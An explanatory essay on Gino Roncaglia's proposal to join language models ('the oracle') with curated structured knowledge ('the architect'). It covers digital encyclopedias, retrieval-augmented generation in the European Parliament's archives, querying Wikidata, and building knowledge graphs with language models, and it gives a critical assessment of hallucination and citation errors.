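# Gino Roncaglia's proposal to combine language models with structured, curated knowledge

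## The two ways of organising knowledge and the case for joining them

Gino Roncaglia, an Italian scholar of digital publishing, proposes combining two ways of handling knowledge. Encyclopedias and library catalogues use an ordered approach controlled by people, while generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses a statistical one. The ordered approach is dependable but cannot keep up with the volume of information online. Generative AI can handle that volume but sometimes invents things, so Roncaglia hopes each approach can make up for the other's weakness.

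Roncaglia, who teaches digital publishing and digital humanities at Roma Tre University in Rome, makes the proposal at the end of *L'architetto e l'oracolo* (2023), "The Architect and the Oracle", a book for general readers with no English edition. The book, published by Laterza, has twenty-one chapters in four parts, on digital encyclopedias, generative AI, personal memories in digital form, and libraries in science fiction. Vivarelli (2024), in a review also titled *L'architetto e l'oracolo*, thinks all four parts address the same question of whether people can still build complex works in a digital environment full of short fragments. Roncaglia thinks they can, provided they understand both ways of organising knowledge and then combine them.

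The names "architect" and "oracle" come from the *Matrix* films. In the interview *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, Roncaglia describes the films' Architect as an elderly man in an immaculate office at the top of a skyscraper, and the Oracle as a woman who receives visitors in her kitchen and works through empathy. Both characters are AI systems, but in the book only the oracle stands for AI, while the architect stands for a long human practice of classifying, describing and checking.

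### The architect

Encyclopedias are Roncaglia's main example of that practice. *Encyclopedias and encyclopedism in the era of the Web* (Roncaglia, 2021) divides their digital history into four stages. The first was text-only services. In 1980 the Ohio library organisation OCLC announced a trial that would put an encyclopedia on the family television set in 200 homes. The second was multimedia CD-ROMs, including Microsoft's Encarta, which sold 350,000 copies in a year after its price fell from $295 to $99. The third was web encyclopedias, above all Wikipedia, which started in 2001 on the server of Nupedia, a slightly older project with expert authors and peer review. In the fourth stage, which Roncaglia called the current one in 2021, the encyclopedia becomes a database that software can query.

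Such a database stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value:

- Albert Ducrocq → year of birth → 1921
- Calliope → inventor → Albert Ducrocq

Ducrocq was a French pioneer of cybernetics, and Calliope was the text- and poetry-generating machine he invented in 1952. The value in the second line is the subject of the first, so a program can go from the machine to its inventor's year of birth without reading any prose. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the possible relations between them. Here it might state that Ducrocq is a person, that Calliope is a machine, and that a person has exactly one year of birth, so that software could flag a second year of birth as an error.

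Linked open data is openly published structured data whose items link to items in other datasets. *Tra semantizzazione del sapere e "fantasia" generativa* (Turbanti, 2024), the most detailed review of the book, gives the example of Ducrocq, who has an entry in both the French national library's data portal and the Virtual International Authority File, a shared register of names for library catalogues. A link between the two entries lets a program identify them as being about the same man. DBpedia turns Wikipedia's content into structured data, as these registers do with names. The larger ambition was the semantic web, in which machines could use the web's information as readily as people do.

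Roncaglia says linked open data gives the architect "very powerful tools" against fragmentation (p. 65, quoted in Vivarelli), but adds that these tools cover only selected parts of the world's information.

### The oracle

A large language model starts from no such structure. Roncaglia's article *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa* (2023), which appeared a few months before the book and covers much of the same ground, describes how developers build such a model. They collect a large body of text, the training corpus, and use software to cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the Italian *dinosauro* might become *dino* and *sauro*). They then train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Each token acquires a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the contexts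 in which it occurs, so tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. The network also adjusts each vector to the surrounding text. For example, *pesca* means both "peach" and "fishing" in Italian, and its vector moves towards that of "orange" when it appears near "juice" and towards that of "hunting" when it appears near "net". To answer a question, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

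This procedure does not look up records. A database returns nothing when queried about a person it does not contain, whereas a language model can nearly always continue the text with something plausible. This is why models hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or have no source. In December 2022 Roncaglia asked ChatGPT for an academic article on the effects of electric light in medieval Florence. It wrote that electricity had lengthened the working day and encouraged new visual arts, and cited an essay by Leonardo da Vinci on the subject. By April 2023 a newer version pointed out the mistake in the question. Roncaglia attributed the improvement to a larger corpus and, probably more, to human trainers who had rewarded factual answers, and noted that the basic mechanism had stayed the same.

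Even so, Roncaglia does not dismiss the technology. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a label Roncaglia rejects for two reasons. First, as Turbanti reports the argument, tokens are so small that a model that composes text from them is not copying. Second, Roncaglia holds that the numbers carry meaning. He speaks of a "quantitative semantics" (p. 94) and relates it to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use.

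Bender and colleagues charged that models put words together by probability without any reference to meaning. The point about copying answers a cruder charge, so the reply to theirs rests on the point about semantics, which answers about half of it. In the 2023 article Roncaglia separates two senses of "semantics". If semantics is the study of meaning, a model's vectors hold a great deal of it. If it is the study of how signs relate to the world outside language, Roncaglia grants that the vectors belong to syntax, because they capture only relations within language. This concession matters more than whether the vectors are called semantic, because it also explains the Florence answer. Numbers that reflect how people write about Florence and about electric light do not, on their own, record whether medieval Florence had electric light.

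Roncaglia has since softened the oracle metaphor too. In the 2024 interview that accompanies Vivarelli's review, he called it "only a metaphor" and described a generative system as more a grey box than a black one. Engineers know a good deal about the machinery, and the quality of the output depends on things people can specify and change: the corpus, the human-supervised training, the network's design and the wording of the request. But a gap remains between mechanism and behaviour. In Corriere del Ticino's *L'AI tra tecnologia e filosofia* (2026), Roncaglia argued that this gap has grown so wide that the behaviour needs interpreting even though the low-level workings are familiar. The grey box metaphor suits his proposal better than the oracle did, because it allows for people curating the system's inputs.

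### Where Wikipedia fits

Lauro Colasanti, whom Roncaglia thanks for comments on the 2023 article, adopts the figures of the architect and the oracle but finds that the architect alone cannot account for Wikipedia. *Il sapere digitale* (Colasanti, 2024), a review for the magazine doppiozero, opens with Darwin, who showed how complex living things can arise without a designer. Colasanti argues that Wikipedia owes its success partly to careful structuring in advance and partly to a similar undesigned process, in which countless contributors, many with no special authority, negotiate and sometimes fight over the text, and the better definitions survive. Colasanti sees this more obscure kind of order even more clearly in generative AI. If so, the book's chief modern example of architecture already works partly like the oracle. Colasanti also asks whether people always consciously arrange their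 words when they speak.

Wikipedia's history supports Colasanti. Nupedia, with its appointed experts and formal review, was the more architectural project, but Wikipedia outlasted it.

Roncaglia allows for this in *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, which describes Wikipedia as individual contributions "slotting into a solid editorial structure" and says that the architectural model is not exhaustive, because some knowledge always falls outside tidy frameworks. The architect's share in Wikipedia also includes a record of every revision, so a reader can find out who changed a sentence and an editor can change it back. A model's weights contain no such history for a sentence it produces. Colasanti's point therefore counts against an architect who plans everything in advance, but much less against one who keeps knowledge open to inspection and correction, and the proposal needs only the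 second kind.

### The argument for joining them

Roncaglia makes the case in the book's conclusions, on pages 190 and 191, which Vivarelli and Turbanti both quote. He first argues that information grows so fast that trying to chase it and label every item is almost hopeless. According to Vivarelli, the figures in the quotations at the front of the book rise from 350 million for a Chinese imperial encyclopedia to four billion for Wikipedia and many hundreds of billions for training corpora. This is a convincing argument against trying to catalogue everything, but a much weaker one against what libraries actually do, because they select what they hold, and a catalogue of those holdings does not fail when the web doubles in size.

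The semantic architecture also proved too expensive to build on a large scale, according to Turbanti, especially for most web data, which has no order to begin with. Ontologies had seemed the right tool for restoring some control, and linked open data an easier way to do it. Neither reviewer gives a cost figure, and Turbanti's evidence is indirect. She points out that the big linked-data portals draw on catalogues and name registers that librarians had already put in order. She also cites the library scholar Riccardo Ridi, who says the semantic web has produced "small oases" of better data that never merged into a single global space. Her Google Scholar searches for "semantic web" returned about 154,000 results from 2001 to 2011 and 111,000 from 2012 to 2023, though she warns that the tool is imprecise.

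All of this fits the claim about cost, but it also fits other explanations. Ridi holds that the original vision underestimated social, psychological, ethical and cultural problems as well as economic ones. This matters for the proposal because a machine that labels cheaply removes the obstacle if it was labour, but not if institutions disagreed about categories or saw no reason to publish their data.

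Roncaglia writes that language models can master and reuse large amounts of information with little or no organisation, in "surprisingly effective" forms (p. 191). Their answers are also unreliable, for the reasons the Florence example illustrates. The premise about their capacity has aged best of all the premises. The premise about their unreliability is less stable, since Roncaglia himself, as Turbanti reports, expected hallucinations to become fewer and less serious without disappearing. Turbanti adds that generative AI increases the quantity of data on the web and so may worsen the disorder it is supposed to help with.

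Roncaglia concludes that the architect and the oracle should collaborate. This is a reasonable hope, but his premises do not establish that the combination will work. A model that labels documents can add its own mistakes to the catalogue, where they look as trustworthy as everything else. Whether the joint system beats either part depends on how often the model errs and how much checking people can do, and Roncaglia gives no figures for either. If the only reason for keeping the architect were that models make mistakes, the case for it would also weaken as models became more accurate.

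A passage on archives, which Turbanti quotes in full from page 124, gives a better reason. The architect treats an archive as a structure to keep in order on firm principles, beginning with the need to reflect the institution that produced the documents, while the oracle treats it as material to absorb and turn into something new. So Roncaglia leaves preservation, description and the precise retrieval of a single document to the architect, and the production of new content from old to the oracle. Even a model that never made a mistake could not take over the architect's work just by answering well, because a historian may need the letter itself, with its date and its place in a minister's files, rather than an accurate paraphrase.

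The division is less clear elsewhere in the book. On page 124, description includes metadata (structured information about a document, such as its author, date and subject), which makes metadata the architect's work. Yet in the last of the nine theses that close the part on AI, according to Turbanti's summary, Roncaglia expects metadata for very large databases to be produced automatically. Both can hold if people set the categories and check the results while a model drafts the entries, but neither review reports that Roncaglia says this.

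Just after citing page 20, Turbanti reports that Roncaglia also describes a possible fifth stage, in which generative AI becomes part of semantic encyclopedias. Turbanti adds that the use of Wikipedia in training corpora is already a step in that direction. The 2021 article anticipated this idea by including in the fourth stage voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which used structured data to help answer spoken questions. Generative AI would give that conversational layer a far greater command of language and a new capacity for invention.

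The reviews present the combination as a hope and a direction. Vivarelli calls the book's ending a wish and endorses it, and Capaccioni (2025), in *Gino Roncaglia, L'architetto e l'oracolo*, writes that the two ways of organising knowledge look opposed but could enter into dialogue. No reviewer describes how a model would consult an ontology, who would settle conflicts between them, or what result would count as success. When Vivarelli asked in 2024 for research in this direction, Roncaglia named retrieval-augmented generation, which first finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and then has a model answer from them.

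## Answering from curated documents: retrieval-augmented generation

In the 2024 interview with Vivarelli, Roncaglia called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) the most significant line of research towards the collaboration he had hoped for. RAG combines generative AI with information retrieval, the older search techniques behind catalogues and databases, to improve results and reduce hallucinations. He thought it especially relevant to fields that had traditionally belonged to the architect, where precise information is vital.

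Archivists and librarians had already seen the appeal of retrieval-augmented generation. Di Marcantonio (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale, Large Language Models (LLMs) e Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, considers hallucinations unavoidable for now in language models, but completely unacceptable in a service meant to provide reliable information about cultural heritage. She proposes reducing them by pairing the model with a search of chosen sources. She also sees questions in ordinary language as an easier way to search Italy's library and archive records. These are spread across many separate online systems, each with its own search paths and sometimes with labels, such as "authority heading", that confuse newcomers.

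### From a question to a cited answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks anything. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred tokens long, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. These vectors work like the token vectors in the previous section, except that each one represents a whole passage. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search software looks for the passages whose vectors are most like it. A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

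cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the products. |q| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula gives a value between −1 and 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose a historian asks a small town's archive why the council closed the river port in 1957. In this invented example, the question's vector is (2, 2, 1), though real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

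| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Council minutes, 1957: barge traffic will end because silt has made the channel too shallow | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Newspaper, 1931: the council closes the river port for two weeks because of a flood | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| Council budget, 1957: money for a new school roof | (0, 0, 3) | 0.33 |

For the minutes, the calculation is (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The newspaper report scores higher despite covering the wrong year because its wording is closer to the question's. The minutes contain the answer but use neither "close" nor "port".

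Many systems re-rank the results before using them. Verna, Testa and La Gorga, in *LLM e Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) per le biblioteche*, describe this step as a second pass over the best results by a more sophisticated model. In this case, that model could take the year into account and move the minutes to the top. If the system keeps the best two passages, it then puts both into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. A good answer would be that silt had made the channel too shallow for barges, with a citation to the minutes.

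Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the language model itself. Verna and colleagues point out that a library can therefore update its collection without paying to retrain the model, and that a reader can trace an answer back to its source. They also note that a RAG system needs more computing power than a model alone and can be slow to answer.

### Where it goes wrong

A search can only return what the collection contains. If nobody had scanned the 1957 minutes, the flood report would still rank first, and the model might answer that the council closed the port because of a flood. The model should reply that the collection does not contain the answer, but a score of 0.94 does not indicate that the answer is missing.

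Splitting documents into passages causes less obvious errors. If the date is at the top of the minutes and the decision is on the third page, the passage with the decision won't include the year. Overlapping passages help when a cut falls in the middle of an argument, but to keep the year, the system would need to attach the document's date to every passage.

The search can also pick the wrong passage, as the flood report shows. *Automatic Source Attribution Evaluation* (2025), a study of RAG on parliamentary debates, makes a first attempt to evaluate the search for sources as a separate problem. A separate evaluation is sensible because a test that scores only final answers can miss a failed search when the model answers correctly from its training.

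Even when given the right passages, a model can write something they do not support. It might add that the railway had taken the port's trade, which is a plausible reason for a river port to close but appears in neither passage. According to Verna and colleagues, relying too much on retrieval can make answers fragmentary, while relying too much on generation can make them inaccurate.

The model can cite the wrong document even when its answer is right. It may correctly blame the silt but cite the flood report, or cite the minutes for the claim about the railway. The cited document exists and the link works, so readers will not discover the mistake unless they open the document. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) examined the references in an AI research assistant's literature reports because there was still little evidence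 on the stability and possible biases of such citation systems.

An answer can also be false even when it is faithful to its source. The minutes record the reason the council gave, but a historian may have grounds to doubt that reason.

### The European Parliament's archives

Roncaglia's example of RAG was the archives of the European Parliament, which he said had used it to build a reliable way to query more than 100,000 documents. He was struck by how the system combined fluent, personalised replies with accurate information and citations, and he concluded that the oracle and the architect really can collaborate. This was an early verdict, as Vivarelli submitted the interview on 3 November 2024, less than two weeks after the AI company Anthropic announced its part in the project on 21 October (Davies, 2024, *An AI tool is making the European Parliament's history easier to understand*).

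Delépine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, gives the archives' own account of the design. Archivists first process a fonds, a group of documents that grew out of the work of one body or person, then load the documents into the system with metadata such as type, reference number, title and year. Software cuts the documents into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model is multilingual, so users can ask a question in one of the EU's 24 official languages and find passages in another.

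The system runs two searches for each question. A keyword search based on names returns its ten best results, and a vector search returns the twenty with the highest cosine similarity. The system re-ranks all thirty and keeps at most eight, dropping any that score below 0.4 times the top score. Anthropic's Claude then writes the answer at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes it choose the most probable next token each time. This makes answers more repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

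Delépine writes that RAG avoids the hallucination problem, but gives no error rate, and the design does not justify so strong a claim. The cutoff depends on the best score, so it falls when every passage is a poor match, and the best of them still gets through. Without another safeguard, the model receives material that looks relevant to a question the archive cannot answer.

The limit of eight passages also matters, because at 300 tokens each they come to about 2,400 tokens, or a few pages. That may be plenty for finding out when a committee discussed fishing quotas, but it is very little for explaining how the Parliament's view of fishing changed over forty years. Visitors to the website of the Archives of the European Parliament are chatting with a model that receives a handful of excerpts, although the website tells them they can "chat directly with the Archive's documents".

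The number of documents the tool searches is unclear. Roncaglia gives a figure of 100,000, while Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* gives 2.1 million. The Archives of the European Parliament's *2024 Jahresbericht* (annual report) puts the full holdings at about five million records. It also describes a public dashboard with more than 3.2 million documents from 1952 to 2004, but the tab for asking the AI questions covers only 1952 to 1994. Of the larger figures, only Anthropic's refers to the AI assistant itself. Roncaglia may have had an earlier version or a narrower collection in mind.

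People asked the tool 7,865 questions in ordinary language in 2024. Sessions on the dashboard as a whole rose from 6,374 in 2023 to 14,996 in 2024, an increase of 135%, although the annual report lists it as 235%.

None of this measures accuracy. The annual report also gives a satisfaction score of 4.83 out of 5, but it covers research requests that the archives' staff handled. Anthropic, the supplier, claims an 80% reduction in the time needed to search and analyse documents.

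The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a critic, gives the most detailed account of testing, having obtained internal documents through an access request. According to ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), the Parliament tried thirty questions in French on Claude and Amazon's Titan model. ICCL objects that the Parliament considered no alternative without a language model and gave the general public access to a system designed for researchers without assessing it for that use.

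ICCL's main example of an error is less convincing. Claude named "Robert Schuman 7" as a first president, but ICCL refers at one point to the president of the European Commission and at another to the president of the Parliament. The answer is wrong for the Commission, whose first president was Walter Hallstein, but defensible for the Parliament, because Schuman became the first president of the European Parliamentary Assembly, as the Parliament was then called, in 1958. ICCL suggests that the 7 comes from the address of a Brussels café. It could also be a citation number, since the system passes up to eight passages to the model, but ICCL does not say whether retrieval was on during the test. The size of the test is a stronger criticism, because thirty questions in one language are too few to show much about a system that takes questions in 24 languages about four decades of documents.

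Other parliaments have adopted similar systems without waiting for better evidence. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), Chile's Chamber of Deputies modelled its assistant, ArchileBot, on the European system. The IPU says ArchileBot uses RAG so that official documents always support its responses, but retrieval only makes this more likely and cannot guarantee it.

Roncaglia had argued that labelling everything was almost hopeless, and RAG does let an archive answer questions without building an ontology first. But the archive still has to bear the cost of preparing the documents, and the quality of the oracle's answers depends on a large amount of this work by the architect. In 2024 the Parliament's archives spent about €1.26 million of a €1.74 million budget on processing and scanning paper records. Staff also checked more than 102,000 records. In material from the Parliament's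 second and third terms, 3% had faults that needed correcting. The faults staff found included conflicting dates, missing digital copies and unreadable documents, any of which could make a search fail in the ways the river port example shows.

### From archives to library reference

Roncaglia returned to the subject with a harder case for language models, the reference service, in which librarians help readers find sources. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing books and articles. Roncaglia (2025), in *Verso il reference generativo?* ("Towards generative reference?"), calls these inventions "bibliographic hallucinations" and argues that they can be reduced by writing better prompts, giving the model a specific role, using models that reason before they answer, and connecting the models to traditional search tools. He gives a practical example in which different models recommend reading,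 and concludes that they can do this accurately by combining generation with retrieval.

Roncaglia's conditions are that people choose the models carefully, configure them and use them with expertise, and that libraries balance innovation with rigorous method and ethical awareness. He thinks the result can support reference work but cannot replace the full range of a librarian's skills. This position is more cautious than his praise for the Parliament's system, and more useful, because it ties accuracy to how people set up and use the tool. It does not settle whether a student without that expertise would get equally good recommendations.

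In *Leggere in biblioteca* (2026), Vivarelli applies RAG to searching and browsing library collections. Readers who use a catalogue usually want a particular book, while those who browse the shelves want to choose one. BiblioRAG, a prototype from a research project involving Roma Tre, Sapienza and Turin universities, links metadata, texts and AI-generated content so that people can explore a library's collections in both ways. Vivarelli describes it as both "deterministic" and "probabilistic", which is close to combining the architect and the oracle. An unexpected result could be welcome to someone browsing, but in the Parliament's archives it would more often be a mistake.

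### Whether better models make retrieval unnecessary

Roncaglia's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations is plausible, since a model can more easily give the right answer when the answer is in its prompt. A simple way to measure the effect would be to give the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages, and have people check every statement and citation. The Parliament's test does not show how much retrieval contributes, because it compared two models. Nor does the improvement in reference work, which Roncaglia credits to several techniques.

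A sceptic could reply that archives might soon not need retrieval-augmented generation if models rarely invent anything. Models improve every year, and Roncaglia himself expected hallucinations to become fewer and less serious.

But a model that rarely invents facts may still lack the answer. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and answers half of the other 300 incorrectly, giving 150 wrong answers. Another answers only 400 correctly but answers just 5% of the other 600 incorrectly, giving 30 wrong answers and leaving 570 questions unanswered. The second model is safer, and retrieval could also help it more by supplying some of the missing facts.

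Better models may well change how retrieval works. A model that can search several times and read whole files would depend less on eight short passages. But it would still need access to the files, since a model cannot learn from a document missing from its training corpus, and many archive records have never been online. Even if the historian's model never guessed, it would need the 1957 minutes to explain why the port had closed.

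## Knowledge graphs and Wikidata as sources, and language models as their builders

For some questions, no passage contains the answer. A reader might ask how many French inventors born in the 1920s built machines that wrote poetry. Unless someone has already counted them, a search for similar passages will at best return a few articles about individual inventors. A knowledge graph, a database of linked facts like those about Albert Ducrocq and Calliope, can supply the count.

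Volunteers edit Wikidata, the largest open knowledge graph, which the Wikimedia movement runs alongside Wikipedia. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) reports that it has about 119 million entries and that some 24,000 volunteers expand it each month. Each entry has a number beginning with Q, and each kind of relation has a number beginning with P. The numbers remove an ambiguity that remains in passages of text. "Calliope" is also the name of a Greek muse and of a steam organ, and each can have its own number in a graph.

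A statement in Wikidata can carry references, and editors can keep a claim they no longer accept by marking it as deprecated. Schimmenti's doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, *Structuring Cultural Heritage Content and Context* (2026), gives the example of the *Demodocus*, a dialogue of disputed authorship whose link to Plato is marked as deprecated in Wikidata.

### Asking Wikidata about Ducrocq

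To answer a question such as "When was the inventor of Calliope born?" from Wikidata, a language model has to write a query in SPARQL, the query language of linked data, using Wikidata's numbers for the relevant items and relations. *OmniRetrieval* (2026) describes a workable method, part of a system for searching several kinds of source. Software links the names in the question to their Q-numbers, then lists up to thirty relations for each, choosing those whose labels are closest in meaning to the question. The model picks from the list and fills in a query template.

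In the query below, Qxxx stands for Calliope's number, P61 is the relation for a discoverer or inventor, and P569 is the relation for a date of birth:

```
SELECT ?inventor ?born WHERE {
  wd:Qxxx wdt:P61 ?inventor .
  ?inventor wdt:P569 ?born
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the database to fill. The second line finds whoever invented Calliope, and the third finds that person's date of birth. If Wikidata holds both facts, it returns Ducrocq's number and a date in 1921, and the model can write that Albert Ducrocq, who invented Calliope, was born in 1921. But this short form of query returns values without their references, so a system meant to cite a source for each fact must also fetch the full Wikidata statement.

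The query can run without errors and still return a wrong answer. If the software links the name to the steam organ, the result could be Joshua Stoddard, who patented that instrument in 1855 and was born in 1814. The model would then give a fluent answer based on a real Wikidata entry.

A query that uses the wrong relation often returns nothing. If an editor has recorded Ducrocq as Calliope's creator, which is a separate relation in Wikidata, a query for its inventor comes back empty. The result is also empty if nobody has entered the fact. The coverage of Ducrocq illustrates how such gaps arise. Roncaglia's book pointed out that the Italian Wikipedia had no article about him. Someone had written one by the time Turbanti reviewed the book in 2024, but the English Wikipedia still had none. When the result is empty, the system should tell the reader, because a model that falls back on its training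 instead may invent an answer.

Letting the model try again helps with some of these failures. The system in *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English* (2025), which won a 2025 competition for turning questions into queries, breaks the task into steps, looks up identifiers, runs a draft query and uses the feedback to revise it. That can repair a query that crashes or finds nothing, but the feedback from the steam organ query would not show that anything was wrong.

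### Wikimedia's own connections

Wikimedia has built tools to give models the right Wikidata identifiers. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's German association, opened a vector database of Wikidata to the public. It turns statements into vectors so that a program can search them by meaning, and combines this with keyword search and re-ranking, much as the European Parliament's archives do with passages. *Wikidata MCP* (Saadé, 2025) presents a companion tool based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. A model can use the tool to search for entries, see which relations exist, and run SPARQL queries. Saadé aims to reduce invented identifiers and false assumptions about how Wikidata is organised.

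Vector search ranks entries by similarity, so a near match can come above the right one, as the flood report did in the river port example. It works well for finding Calliope from a vague description such as "French poetry machine of the 1950s", but poorly for establishing a date. A sensible system would use vector search to find the entry's number and then a query to get the fact.

Wikimedia Deutschland says that models can draw on "verified data" in this way and make fewer mistakes, but it gives no measurements, and "verified" is too strong. Pastor-Sánchez (2025), in *De la web semántica a la web sintética*, considers Wikidata key infrastructure for generative AI but lists vandalism, bias, errors and uneven coverage among its problems. The vector database at first covered only 30 million entries, about a quarter of Wikidata, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for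 you and AI developers* (2025). At launch the search supported English, French and Arabic, but not Italian.

### Whether the graph improves the answer

Graphs do not improve every kind of answer. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites recent studies in which graph-based retrieval often did worse than ordinary retrieval-augmented generation on real-world tasks. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) finds that structure generally helps a system combine facts but makes it worse at looking up single ones. One method was more accurate on questions that needed several linked facts and slightly less accurate on questions that needed only one. Another did worse than plain retrieval on two standard question sets but handled complex relations better.

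This fits the Ducrocq example. Any article about Ducrocq is likely to give a year of birth, so a passage search will find it. The graph becomes useful when the question names the machine but not Ducrocq.

Laurenzi, Callisto De Donato and Porumboiu (2026), in *A Hybrid LLM–Knowledge Graph Architecture for Information Retrieval in Smart Buildings*, tested a system combining a language model with a knowledge graph on a two-storey house. The graph described the rooms, walls and sensors, and a separate database held the sensor readings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet turned questions into queries and results into prose. The researchers built one version with RDF, the format used for linked data, and another with a property graph, an alternative format, and asked both the same nine questions. The RDF version answered five at least partly correctly, and the property graph version six.

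Both versions could list the rooms on the first floor and report a room's temperature. Neither could count the sensors in the building or say where the humidity sensors were, because the model failed to write a correct query. The way the facts were stored was not the cause, since a graph should be far better suited to counting than a set of passages. The model also failed when it was given a long description of the house, because it looked for temperature readings in the graph, which did not contain them. The researchers suspected that the description held too much information, and the queries worked once they had cut it to under 5,000 tokens.

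Even five out of nine may overstate how well the system works, because the instructions for the RDF version included a sample query for what is in the kitchen, and one of the test questions was about the kitchen. Newer models would probably write better queries, though. Nine questions about one house are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers did not run the same questions without a graph.

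### Building the graph from disordered material

In the ninth thesis of the book's part on AI, Roncaglia expects language models to help build structured knowledge as well as draw on it. According to Turbanti, the thesis covers automatic metadata and the creation of standardised, well-described databases from collections that have no uniform structure. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) cites a roadmap by Pan and colleagues that covers using graphs to enhance language models, using language models to enhance graphs, and fully integrating the two. Roncaglia's hope of collaboration is closest to full integration, but most working systems use only one of the two to enhance the other.

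Roncaglia also considers personal memories, such as the records that phones and apps collect about their owners. Turbanti reports that Roncaglia sees this material as a promising use for the architect and the oracle together. Analysing it would raise the question of which ontologies to build, and generative AI could then let people search it easily.

Schimmenti tested the idea on cultural heritage texts. Libraries and archives have published much of their metadata as linked data, but the contents of the documents still cannot be queried, and building graphs by hand costs too much. Roncaglia saw the same obstacle in the semantic web.

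In one experiment, Schimmenti gave Llama 3.3 an archive's biographical note on Andrea Costa, a founder of the Italian socialist movement. For each paragraph, the model classified the events it found (such as a birth or a political action), answered set questions about each event, and put the answers into a fixed form. A script then converted the forms into a graph. Of the 51 events, 46 fitted the form. Precision (the share of extracted information that was correct) was 0.947, and recall (the share of the information in the text that the model extracted) was 0.982.

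These high scores come from one unusually clear document. Schimmenti and a colleague checked the output against the text themselves, without a reference version prepared in advance, and did not compare the method with a simpler one.

The errors are more revealing than the averages. In two cases, the model's output expressed uncertainty that the form had no proper place for. The first concerns a failed rising in Bologna that Costa helped organise in 1874 and that the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin was due to join. The model recorded Bakunin's role as "expected participant". The phrase is reasonable, but Schimmenti points out that a query for participants would mix people who took part with people who were only supposed to. The note also says that Bakunin slipped away incognito, just as he had arrived, a detail missing from the simplified record that the thesis prints. In the second case, the model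 worked out a correct date but renamed the field "presumed_starting_date", which broke the form.

A larger experiment used Wikipedia articles about suspected forgeries, such as the Donation of Constantine, and compared three models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Schimmenti scored them with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| What the models had to extract | F1, lowest to highest |
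|---|---|
| The document's alleged details, such as author and date | 0.965–0.991 |
| The scholars who gave an opinion on it | 0.709–0.803 |
| The scholars' hypotheses about its real origin | 0.655–0.749 |

The models did best on the kind of information a catalogue holds and worst on what historians argue about. This supports the ninth thesis as it applies to metadata in the narrow sense, but gives much less support to turning whole debates into a database. Mistakes also spread from one step to the next. When a model wrongly identified someone as a scholar with an opinion, it then produced false arguments for that person. Newer models may narrow these gaps. Running costs were already low, at more than $20 for 45 articles with Claude and $5 to $10 with the others, not counting the experts' time.

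A language model can also write something closer to an encyclopedia than a knowledge graph. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* describes wikis that a language model compiles by rewriting a collection into linked pages with citations. It cites a comparison by Cochran (2026) in which the wiki was better at combining information from several papers, while ordinary passage search was better at finding single facts.

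In all of these cases, the model's errors end up in the source that was supposed to correct it. At a precision of 0.947, about 53 of every 1,000 extracted facts are wrong. If the errors are independent, an answer that combines two facts is correct about 90% of the time (0.947²), and one that combines five is correct about 76% of the time. The errors therefore do the most damage to answers that combine many facts, even though combining facts is the main reason to prefer a graph to passages.

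An error also becomes harder to spot once it appears in query results, where another model can retrieve and cite it. Schimmenti therefore argues that a graph should label machine-extracted statements and keep them distinct from archivists' own statements. This is a good rule, but it works only if later systems preserve the label, and a short query like the one about Ducrocq would return the value without it.

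### Looking up facts and reasoning with rules

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic, and Roncaglia's architect and oracle closely resemble these two parts. Laurenzi and colleagues similarly describe their system as a hybrid of symbolic AI (the graph) and sub-symbolic AI (the language model). Roncaglia does not appear to use the term "neuro-symbolic" himself. Turbanti's review, the fullest, covers the book's treatment of ontologies and linked open data at length without using that term, "knowledge graph" or "Wikidata".

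The comparison is also looser than it seems. In the Ducrocq example, the database only matched a pattern and returned stored values, whereas a system that reasons with rules can derive statements nobody entered. Given that Calliope is a poetry generator and that every poetry generator is a machine, it can conclude that Calliope is a machine. It can also reject statements that cannot be true. Under a rule that nobody invents anything before being born, it would reject a draft entry that gave Ducrocq's birth year as 1961, because his Calliope dates from 1952. It would accept 1912, a slip for 1921, because that date doesn't break the rule.

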